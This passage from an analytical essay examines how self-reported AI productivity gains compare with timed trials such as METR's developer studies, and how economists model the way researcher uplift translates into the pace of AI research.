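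The answers should differ when returns diminish. Suppose a researcher does the most promising work first, so a second month of unaided work would add only 0.4 times as much value as the first. If the researcher's value uplift is 1.4x, the correct answers are "two months" and "71%". Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the ratios of values and times are equal when value is homogeneous of degree one, but here it isn't. A modeller who converts both answers into uplift factors gets 2x from one and 1.4x from the other, even though the respondent has made no mistake.

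Answers in copies should be somewhat higher than answers in months because coordinating takes effort, but respondents may also think in whole people and round 1.4 copies to one or two.

METR was surprised that answers given in months did not match answers given as fractions. Diminishing returns could explain some of this mismatch if the answers in months were higher. METR was also surprised that answers about copies were not clearly higher. This is harder to explain, unless respondents ignored coordination or gave a similar number each time.

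The choice of wording matters for a model because making researchers faster is not the same as hiring more of them. In models such as the one Cunningham and colleagues use, twice as many researchers can make less than twice as many discoveries. If such a model represents AI as extra researchers, its input should be the number of copies. The number of months would be too low, because someone who works twice as fast doesn't have to coordinate with a second person. METR's respondents didn't clearly separate the two measures, so a forecaster can't recover the difference from their answers.

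## How self-reported speedups compare with timed work

Even a well-worded question helps only if respondents know the answer. To check this, researchers have to time people at work and ask the same people how much AI helped. METR did both in its first trial, in early 2025, and found that developers believed AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down. The slowdown reflects the tools of that period, which are far weaker than today's. The trial still matters to forecasters because it is the main evidence on how far self-reported uplift can differ from true uplift.

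### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers working on open-source projects they already knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task, in which case they could choose any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on revisions after code review.

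Developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, which rules out a common source of error. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests, and AI can increase both without anyone getting more done, for example by writing wordier code.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They could use AI on 136 of them and not on the other 110. By chance, the AI tasks were slightly harder (the developers' forecasts for working without AI averaged 116 minutes for these tasks and 106 for the others), so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with a regression:

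log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the forecast for the task without AI, and ε is random variation. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, which came to +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Without the adjustment, it would have been +34%.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% saving and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers' final estimate implies that they worked at 1.25x their normal speed with AI (1 ÷ 0.80), but tasks took 19% longer, so the measured figure was 0.84x (1 ÷ 1.19).

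The developers were wrong about AI's overall effect, but they had a fair idea of which tasks suited it. Their forecast times were clearly correlated with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without), and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

### Criticisms of the trial

Many people objected that the trial was close to a worst case for AI because the developers were experts working on large, mature projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues largely agree. They found larger slowdowns on the tasks developers knew best, and they deny that their result applies to most developers. Other experiments had found that AI helped. In one, by Peng and colleagues, developers using AI built a basic web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues reply that such tasks are unlike most programming and probably resemble the models' training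 data.

Another objection is that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But the slowdown was about the same for those who had, and it didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. For the two developers with more than 50 hours of experience, the combined speedup was about zero. One was roughly 25% faster with AI, which initially suggested that practice eventually helps. The other was slower with AI, and was counted in this group only after telling the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had really used Cursor for over 100 hours.

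Critics also questioned the task times. METR paid $150 an hour, so developers earned more if they took longer, but this would produce a slowdown only if they stretched out the AI tasks more than the others. METR had considered paying a bonus per finished task but decided against it because developers might have split up their tasks or lowered their standards. Becker and colleagues checked the self-reported times against the length of the screen recordings. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the self-reports.

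Becker and colleagues list ten possible factors whose effect on the slowdown is unclear. One is that developers may have taken longer with AI because they did more. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). However, developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks had a smaller slowdown than the others. Another factor is that developers chose the order of their tasks, so they may have left the AI tasks for times when they had less energy.

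In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a developer of the LessWrong forum's software recalls keeping some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended projects also stayed out because they were hard to describe neatly in advance. AI might have helped more with the excluded tasks, and this selection problem later became much worse.

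These criticisms weaken the evidence for the slowdown more than the evidence for the perception gap. The interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, and a few missing tasks could have turned it into a speedup. But even if the true effect was only a 2% slowdown, developers who believed in a 20% saving were still wrong by 22 percentage points. Missing tasks can't explain that error, because METR asked developers about the tasks in the trial.

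### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers it estimates a reduction of 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. These are speed uplifts of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and neither interval excludes zero effect. (*Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of the field, wrongly describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged. It went from 19% slower to 18% less time.)

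METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, mainly because of the refusals and withheld tasks described in the first section. One developer avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to work without AI. Some developers were also less likely to finish the submitted tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them.

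A trial can substantially understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it would help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, for an average saving of 22%. If the developer withheld those two from the trial, the measured saving would be 5%.

METR's argument assumes that the withheld tasks were the ones AI helps with most. Developers chose them based on their own expectations, which had been much too optimistic in the first trial. But those expectations had also been a reasonable guide to which tasks suited AI better than others, and the argument depends only on that comparison between tasks.

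In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) examined how AI's effect varied in the data METR released. AI reduced the time per task by about 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. For the developer who seemed to benefit most, it was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest reductions. Under these assumptions, the overall reduction was about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup.

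This is a rough illustration, not a correction. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that led to large speedups, picked the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a bigger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty. The people who refused to take part could also have gained far more than anyone who agreed. Still, the exercise shows that assuming the missing half looks like the best of what METR observed is not enough to raise METR's raw estimate to an uplift of 2x or more. METR notes that refusals and withheld tasks seem to involve only a minority of developers and tasks, although that minority may include the heaviest users of AI.

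Agents also made the work harder to time. Suppose a developer gives task A to an agent, works on task B for an hour, and then spends ten minutes checking the agent's code. The time for task A could be reported as ten minutes or 70. Some developers told METR that such times were hard to report. METR considers this problem less serious than the missing tasks, but it will matter more as people run more agents at once.

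METR believes, based on conversations with participants, that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. It calls the trial itself "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. A pilot in November 2026 instead randomised which AI model people used, so nobody had to work without AI.

### Estimates from transcripts

METR's transcript analysis also avoids refusals, since it uses work that people had already done with AI. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It measured time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if the person was using several agents. It then used a language model to estimate, from a condensed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful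 parts without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time with AI gives the 1.5x to 13x range in the first section.

The analysis calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on uplift, partly because of the Cadillac tasks discussed in the previous section. Another reason is that the transcripts leave out everything people did without Claude Code, such as meetings, which AI may not have sped up at all.

The language model probably also overestimated the time without AI. METR compared its estimates with 34 human ones, and most of the model's were longer. If someone gave up and closed a session without complaining, the model tended to count the session as a success. It also judged each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice if a person started again in a new session. METR's staff are probably also faster at the work they specialise in than the generic engineer whose time the model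 was estimating.

The bound is soft because people might gain even more from AI in work that the transcripts don't cover, though the author doubts that these seven did. The person with the 13x figure ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may be a real advantage that METR's trials were poorly suited to detect because participants worked on one task at a time, or it may mostly produce extra work of little value.

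METR also asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. All of their answers were lower than the estimates from their transcripts, the reverse of what happened in the 2025 trial. This doesn't show that people have started to underestimate AI, because METR itself says the transcript estimates are too high, and its staff had good reason to be cautious after that trial.

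### Other comparisons of reports and measurements

METR's own 2025 trial was the only study it knew of in May 2026 that had used both a survey and a field experiment to measure the same quantity in the same people. Surveys have tended to find larger gains than experiments have. But most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI may explain some of the difference.

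Survey wording can add to the difference. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, finds more positive results than negative, but notes that the apparent strength of the effect depends partly on how researchers measure it. Some surveys ask only whether people agree that AI has made them more productive. A developer who has become slower can only disagree, which is the same answer a developer who saw no effect would give.

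Other studies combine surveys with records of activity. *Vibe Coding* (2026) compares a 2025 survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, with records from the software company Faros AI. Most respondents felt AI had made them more productive, while the records showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing code. By May 2026, Faros had data on 22,000 developers. Individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. So developers may be right that they write code faster, even if their colleagues lose some of the time saved. The records don't show how much faster each developer was, so they can't replace a trial as a check on self-reports.

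### Why people misjudge the effect of AI

METR's trial showed that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, but not why. The most obvious explanation is that they had nothing to compare their work with. Nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who spent two hours on a task with AI never found out how long it would have taken without it.

The best experiments on the causes use much smaller tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with a total of 2,691 people on tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. In one of them, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did the tasks with or without a chatbot:

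| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted the time without AI quite accurately, and nearly all of the error was in the time with AI. They seem to have overlooked the work of using a chatbot. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds, longer than they had predicted for the whole task with AI.

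It isn't clear that this carries over to surveys of technical workers. It is easy to predict how long adding two numbers takes without AI, because everyone has done it, but people who answer METR's survey have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. The participants were also predicting how long tasks would take before doing them, whereas survey respondents look back on their own work.

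Experience did little to correct the estimates of METR's developers. After many hours of work with AI, their estimate of the time it saved had fallen only from 24% to 20%. In another of their studies, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to do two tasks with or without AI. Those who had used AI were afterwards more inclined to think that it would be faster on simple tasks, and they chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% in the other group. This effect of using AI is the only explanation considered here that is supported by a randomised experiment. It also complicates surveys, because heavy users report the most uplift, and their experience may have increased both their real gains and the error in their estimates.

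People may also mistake less effort for less time. A smaller study by the same team, reported in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found no overall difference in completion times, but participants who used AI rated the tasks 0.61 points less effortful on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest this as a possible source of the error, but they did not test whether feeling less effort makes people underestimate time. The evidence on effort itself is also mixed. When participants in the larger project could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort. Some of METR's developers found work with AI easier, and at least one noticed no difference.

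Developers can also overlook the time they spend waiting. The LessWrong developer admits to often looking at social media while a prompt was running and staying on it long after the prompt finished, though less so during the trial. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers spent about 4% of their time on AI tasks waiting for output, and were idle somewhat more than on other tasks. The waiting and extra idle time are too small to explain most of the gap of about 40 percentage points.

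Poor memory probably explains some of the overestimate. METR's exit survey asked each developer for one estimate covering all their tasks, and the exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after the last task. By then, a few impressive successes may have stood out. But the developers had been just as optimistic before they started, so poor memory can't be the main explanation. More likely, they relied on their original expectations when they looked back. METR could test this by asking for an estimate after each task.

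It is harder to assess whether enthusiasm for a tool inflates people's estimates of the time it saves. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Nearly 400 were very satisfied with it although they thought it saved them only 30 minutes a week, and more than 100 thought it saved them over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. So people who like a tool don't automatically claim that it saves them a lot of time. But the time savings are self-reported, so even the 30-minute estimate could be too high.

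There is less evidence on pressure from employers and colleagues. An engineer whose company spends heavily on AI, and whose colleagues boast of 10x speedups, may be reluctant to report 1.1x. None of these studies tested for this effect. In METR's trial, the experts' forecasts show that a large speedup was the conventional view at the time, and METR's instructions called the project the "Human Uplift Pilot". A survey could test for this pressure simply by telling a random half of respondents that their managers will see their answers.

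### Why the 2025 gap gives no fixed discount

A forecaster could use the error METR found to correct a survey figure of 4x in at least two ways, which give very different results.

The first correction treats the error as a ratio. Developers believed their speedup was 1.25x, but the measured figure was 0.84x, so the true speedup was 0.84 ÷ 1.25, or about 67%, of what they reported. This correction reduces a reported 4x to 2.7x. The second correction treats the error as a share of the time the work would take without AI. Developers thought the work took 80% of that time, but it took 119%, a difference that METR rounds to 40 percentage points. Someone who reports 4x believes their work takes 25% of the time it would take without AI. Adding 40 points gives 65%, so the corrected speedup is 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5x.

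| Reported uplift | Corrected by the ratio | Corrected by 40 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.94x | 0.90x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 4x | 2.7x | 1.5x |

The trial can't show which rule is better, because both fit its one result. The rules give similar estimates when the reported uplift is near 1.25x, but they diverge as it grows, and forecasters now need them for larger uplifts. Both rules also have absurd consequences. Under the ratio rule, a worker who says that AI makes no difference is working at two-thirds of their normal speed. Under the other rule, true uplift can never exceed 2.5x, even if AI does the work instantly, because 40% of the time always remains.

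The ratio of actual to estimated speedup is uncertain. Across METR's confidence interval for the slowdown, a reported 4x speedup would correspond to an actual speedup of between 2.3x and 3.1x. In Yu and colleagues' study of small tasks, participants expected a speedup of about 2.3x and the actual figure was 1.09x. Applying that ratio would reduce a reported 4x to 1.9x.

There is also little reason to expect the error measured in 2025 to apply to a survey in 2026. The developers in the trial judged tools that made little difference or slowed them down, and people may make larger or smaller mistakes about tools that save them hours. Some respondents now know about the trial and may have already lowered their answers, so a discount could correct them twice. The trial also measured speed on tasks that developers had chosen in advance. Correcting for misjudged speed doesn't turn an answer about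 speed into one about value, and there is no reason to expect the same correction to fit answers to METR's value questions.

The gap between self-reported and timed speedups is a good reason to run a model with uplifts well below the reported figure, including values close to 1x, but it doesn't justify picking a single corrected number.

Some forecasters need only the growth of uplift, and the error in self-reports cancels out of that growth under the ratio rule but not under the percentage-point rule. METR's respondents put their uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, which is growth of 54%. The ratio rule cuts both figures by a third, so the growth stays at 54%. The percentage-point rule changes them to 0.86x and 1.11x, which lowers the growth to 30%. A forecaster who relies on growth alone must therefore assume that people's error stayed proportional while the tools changed,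 but METR measured that error in only one period, in early 2025.

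## From one worker's speedup to the pace of AI research

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much AI helps with coding would need to convert that figure twice, first to a researcher's whole output and then to the pace of the laboratory. METR's value questions covered all of a person's work, so the answers (1.4x to 2x) are already estimates of researcher uplift and need only the second conversion, which has to allow for compute.

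### From code to a researcher's whole output

Anthropic's records, rather than a survey, show that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. (The company gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024.) Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

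In July 2026, Kwa worked out what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift. The simplest version of the model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists use when output needs more than one input:

*Y* = *C*^*b* × *N*^(1 − *b*)

*Y* is the value of a researcher's output, *C* is the amount of code, and *N* is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and writing up results. All three are relative to their level before AI, so they start at 1. The exponent *b* is the share of working time that went to coding before AI.

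Under this function, the best way to divide time between coding and other work doesn't depend on how fast either one goes. Faster coding makes an hour of it produce more code, but each extra line is then worth less, and the two effects cancel. A researcher who used to code for half the day should still do so. If AI helps only with code, *N* therefore stays at 1 while *C* rises to *M*, the growth in code output. Researcher uplift *U* is the new value of *Y* divided by the old one:

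*U* = (*M*^*b* × 1) ÷ (1 × 1) = *M*^*b*

With *M* = 8 and *b* = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

The value of *b* is a guess, roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the uplift estimate depends heavily on it. Uplift falls below 2x if researchers spent less than a third of their time coding, and the 16% that Atlassian cites for ordinary developers would give only 1.39x. But that 16% covers only writing code, and a researcher's coding time should also include work such as debugging.

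### Why the elasticity of substitution hardly matters

A Cobb-Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution at one. To find out how much depends on this, Kwa also uses a more general function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which can take other values:

*Y* = [*b* × *C*^ρ + (1 − *b*) × *N*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Let *g* be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers always divide their time in the most productive way, their uplift is

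*U* = [*b* × *g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − *b*]^(1/(σ − 1)).

Anthropic hasn't published *g*, only *M*. The two differ because researchers change how much time they spend coding. Their new share of time on code is *b* × (*g*/*U*)^(σ − 1), so coding time changes by a factor of (*g*/*U*)^(σ − 1). Multiplying this by *g* gives the growth in code:

*M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ − 1)

The first four columns of the table are Kwa's results for *M* = 8 and *b* = 0.5. The last column shows what the formula for *U* would give if we knew only that coding had become eight times as fast.

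| σ | Coding speedup that yields eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift, given eight times the code | Uplift, given an eightfold coding speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x | 2.00x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x | 2.18x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 4.50x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x | 5.70x |

When code is a good substitute for other work, a speedup in coding leads researchers to move most of their time to coding, so a modest speedup is enough to produce eight times the code. When code is a poor substitute, they move time away from coding to whatever is holding them up, so only an enormous speedup could produce eight times the code. That speedup would also free a lot of time for other work, so uplift is similar in both cases.

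The match is so close because 8 happens to be near a special value. For σ near 1, the logarithm of *U* differs from its Cobb-Douglas value by about

*b*(1 − *b*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1).

The first term in the square brackets is the gain from shifting time towards faster work. The second reflects the fact that, at a higher σ, a smaller speedup can explain the same amount of code. The two terms cancel when ln *M* = 2, or *M* ≈ 7.4. Raising σ by one changes uplift by about 2% at *M* = 8 and about 9% at *M* = 10. Kwa thinks Anthropic may already have passed tenfold by the end of that quarter if the trend continued, so the uplift estimate may become more sensitive to σ.

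An estimate based on coding speed doesn't show how researchers changed their use of time. As a result, an eightfold coding speedup could mean an uplift of anywhere from 2.18x to 4.5x for σ between 0.5 and 2. This is a problem for any survey that asks people how much faster they code, because even a perfectly accurate answer would leave researcher uplift uncertain by about a factor of two.

Kwa's lower limit of about 0.5 for σ also comes from the table. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions (σ = 0), researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their code. At σ = 0.3, they would now be coding for only 3.5% of their time, which Kwa finds implausible. But this argument depends on researchers spending their time well. Someone already convinced that more code can't make up for a shortage of good ideas could conclude from the same eightfold rise that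 much of the new code wasn't worth writing.

### What would bring the estimate below 2x

If *b* is one half, uplift is below 2x when useful code has grown less than fourfold. For that to be true, at least half of the code Anthropic now merges would have to be padding or worthless work.

Some of the new code is surely less valuable than the old code. Kwa allows for this with a version of the model that splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, eight times the code implies speedups of 22.6x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code, and an uplift of 2.49x. Other splits that Kwa considers plausible give uplifts between 2.33x and 2.66x.

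AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed both tasks where they could use AI and tasks where they couldn't. Kwa estimates that they added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code became wordier by the same factor, useful output grew only 4.4-fold, and the version of the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. The trial is weak evidence because it involved few people and much older AI models. Becker and colleagues' own comparison found 47% more code per forecast hour. Adjusting by that factor instead would leave Anthropic with 5.4 times the useful output and an uplift of 2.33x in the simple model.

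Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than a factor of two. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and the newer models do not seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later growth must have another cause. The argument is reasonable, but the claim about newer models is anecdotal. Kwa also points out that very productive people may stop reading their code, in which case nobody would notice it getting longer.

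Some of the new code also comes from Cadillac tasks. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Speedups on such code can exceed 20x, but it is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Suppose Anthropic's eight units of code consist of three normal units and five worth a tenth as much. They are then worth 3.5 normal units, and uplift is 1.87x. Kwa's general model already accounts for some of this, because in it each extra line of code is worth less than the one before. A further discount is therefore right only if people write more low-value code than the model predicts.

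Researchers might also spend too much time coding because they enjoy working with agents. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast and σ is 1, so that a researcher should still code for half the time and would have an uplift of 2.24x. If the researcher codes for 80% of the time instead, code output rises by a factor of 5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or eight, while other work falls to 40% of what it was. The true uplift is √(8 × 0.4), or 1.79x, but applying the formula to code output would give 2.83x. The researcher produces more code than with an even split but gets less research done. Kwa expects such misallocation to get worse as AI improves, unlike wordiness, which is closer to a constant factor.

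The figure covers merged code throughout a company that also sells products. According to Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors in the company's API a thousandfold, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but they don't obviously help anyone train better AI. If the gains are concentrated in this kind of work, researcher uplift is lower than the model implies.

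Kwa thinks uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, the simple model would give an uplift of 3.22x. Some colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, accepts that a 2x uplift for a single researcher is plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful code has grown only about 2.5-fold. The simple model would then give 1.58x.

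Rush's numbers are also guesses, but they don't seem extreme, and no single one has to be large for the estimate to fall below 2x. The eightfold rise is better evidence that researcher uplift is well above 1x than that it is above 2x, and it doesn't show that METR's survey figures of 1.4x to 2x are too low for Anthropic.

### From researchers to the laboratory

Researchers who work twice as fast want to run twice as many experiments, but their computers have not become any faster. Kwa handles this with a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, who explains it in the Redwood Research post about Anthropic's 4x survey figure:

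research speedup = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here is the factor by which all researchers speed up in everything they do, and compute is the factor by which their experimental compute grows. The rule applies to faster researchers rather than more researchers, so a survey answer in months fits it better than one in copies.

With compute fixed, only the first part of the rule matters. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, so the table gives results for all three values.

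| Researcher uplift | Speedup if the exponent is 0.3 | Speedup if it is 0.55 | Speedup if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.11x | 1.20x | 1.27x |
| 2x | 1.23x | 1.46x | 1.62x |
| 2.83x | 1.37x | 1.77x | 2.07x |
| 4x | 1.52x | 2.14x | 2.64x |
| Uplift needed to double the pace | about 10x | about 3.5x | about 2.7x |

Because the exponents are below one, an error in the survey produces a smaller proportional error in the estimated speedup of AI research. If a worker reports 4x when the truth is 2x, the report is 100% too high, but with an exponent of 0.55 the estimated research speedup is only 46% too high. An error in the exponent can matter as much as the error in the survey. At a reported 4x, the research speedup ranges from 1.52x to 2.64x depending on which of Greenblatt's exponents is right.

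There is a good argument for making the two exponents add up to one. If everyone in a laboratory worked ten times as fast and had ten times the compute for experiments, research should go ten times as fast, setting aside the tendency of discoveries to get harder over time. The split between 0.55 and 0.45 has much weaker support, because it is Greenblatt's judgement rather than an estimate from data. Such data would be hard to get, since AI companies have increased their staff and their compute at the same time, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of the two.

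Labour also may not replace compute as easily as a Cobb-Douglas rule implies. Researchers with too little compute can think harder about which experiments to run, test ideas on smaller models, or look for bugs before starting a large run, but they will eventually run out of such options. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5 instead of one, with the same weights, an uplift of 2x would give a research speedup of 1.38x instead of 1.46x. An uplift of 4x would give 1.70x instead of 2.14x, and even infinitely fast researchers could not get beyond 2.22x. At an elasticity of one third, that limit would be 1.49x. The choice of formula therefore matters little for METR's survey figures but a great deal for Anthropic's.

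Those who expect labour to be a good substitute for compute point to the past. AI companies have perhaps a hundred times as much compute as they had three or four years ago, while their research labour has grown much less. If the two were poor substitutes and compute were the binding limit today, it would have been an even tighter limit then, and extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing, which seems wrong. But this argument assumes that the mix of work has stayed the same. If the remaining discoveries can only be tested in very large experiments, compute could be a tighter limit now than it was when companies had less of it.

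Compute is also growing, by a factor of three per year according to Kwa, which under the rule speeds up research by about 1.6x annually without any help from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research would go about five times as fast, but AI would have only doubled the pace. A forecaster who attributes the whole speedup to AI will overestimate the feedback loop.

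### Can staff be four times as productive if progress has not doubled?

In April 2026, Anthropic published two claims about Claude Mythos Preview that many readers found hard to reconcile. In the poll described earlier, staff reported a productivity uplift of about 4x, but Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled its overall rate of progress. The system card, as Kwa quotes it, described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling and as mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

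Anthropic's explanation is that gains on individual tasks don't translate one for one into research progress, partly because testing promising ideas at scale takes compute. Kwa agrees that the two claims probably concern different quantities. But under the rule with an exponent of 0.55, a 4x uplift gives a 2.14x research speedup, so the need for compute doesn't quite reconcile them.

Greenblatt adds a step that Kwa leaves out. Only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, in Greenblatt's estimate, and the other third comes from training models with more compute, which faster researchers don't affect. The speedup in overall progress is then

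2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 = 1.76.

If Greenblatt is right about the exponents, staff would have to become about 5.3 times as productive to double overall progress, whereas 3.5 times would double the pace of research alone. With METR's survey figures of 1.4x and 2x, overall progress would be 1.14 and 1.31 times as fast.

Anthropic's estimate of the uplift needed to double the pace of research is harder to accept. The company put it at "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the uplift it observed, or around 40x. For 40x to produce only a doubling in Greenblatt's full calculation, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25, which is below the range Greenblatt considers plausible. Alternatively, labour could be a poor substitute for compute. With Greenblatt's weights and an elasticity of substitution just under 0.5, an uplift of 40x would double the pace of research and one of 4x would raise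 it to about 1.66x. Anthropic hasn't published the elasticity it used, so outsiders can't tell which of these explanations applies. Greenblatt believes 40x would have a much larger effect, and has asked the company to publish its reasoning or let others review it in private.

Some people in the online discussion of Greenblatt's post saw no conflict because of bottlenecks within the company. By the logic of Amdahl's law, most employees could be four times as productive at their own tasks without the company moving much faster.

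Others replied that few bottlenecks are so strict. A company can often do more of the work that has become fast and less of the work that hasn't. If algorithm research went a thousand times as fast while the supply of chips grew at the old rate, AI would surely still improve faster than before, even if both had contributed equally in the past. A company could also move people and money to whichever stage is holding it up, though perhaps not as quickly as its tools improve. Greenblatt accepts the point about bottlenecks but doubts it is the main reason for the gap.

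Greenblatt's own explanation is that the uplift is lower than 4x, at about 1.55x for technical staff as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering alone, with low confidence in both figures. Greenblatt thinks well-informed employees would also give a number closer to 1.5x than to 4x. These estimates rest partly on conversations with employees. Other sceptics based their doubts on METR's 2025 trial and on the enthusiasm of people who work at AI companies. Others took the speed of Anthropic's product releases as outside evidence of a large gain, though that is more relevant to engineering than to research.

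In June 2026, Anthropic explained that staff had compared their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. This weakens the sceptics' argument that the 4x is a product of Cadillac tasks, which that wording mostly excludes. But Anthropic also gave the sceptics some support, saying it expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had shown that developers can overestimate such gains.

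By Greenblatt's method, an uplift of 1.55x would make overall progress about 1.18 times as fast, and an uplift of 4x would make it 1.76 times as fast. Both are below two, so either uplift is consistent with the statement that progress had not doubled. The phrase "well short of" fits 1.18 much better than 1.76. It could also fit an uplift of 4x, but only if researchers' speed matters less, or compute matters more, than in Greenblatt's central estimate. Later evidence doesn't clearly favor either uplift. Anthropic described the AI research abilities of a subsequent model, Claude Mythos 5, as on their expected trendline.

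## Testing for self-sustaining acceleration with survey numbers

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's 4x survey figure to calculate whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in staff or compute. They conclude that the feedback loop is probably still too weak, even taking the 4x at face value, though they think that figure is very likely too high.

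### The condition

Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency. When *A* doubles, a company needs half as much training compute to reach a given level of capability. Progress in algorithms is self-sustaining if *A*'s percentage growth rate rises as *A* rises, even with staff and compute fixed.

Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. The first is direct, since existing ideas can make new ones easier to find or can use up the easy ones. Let *d* be the percentage change in the flow of new improvements when *A* is 1% higher. If *d* were above 1, this effect alone would make progress accelerate, but economists have found values well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, and researchers studying AI algorithms have found the same.

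The indirect effect is the feedback loop through AI itself, which has three links:

- *k* is the elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.
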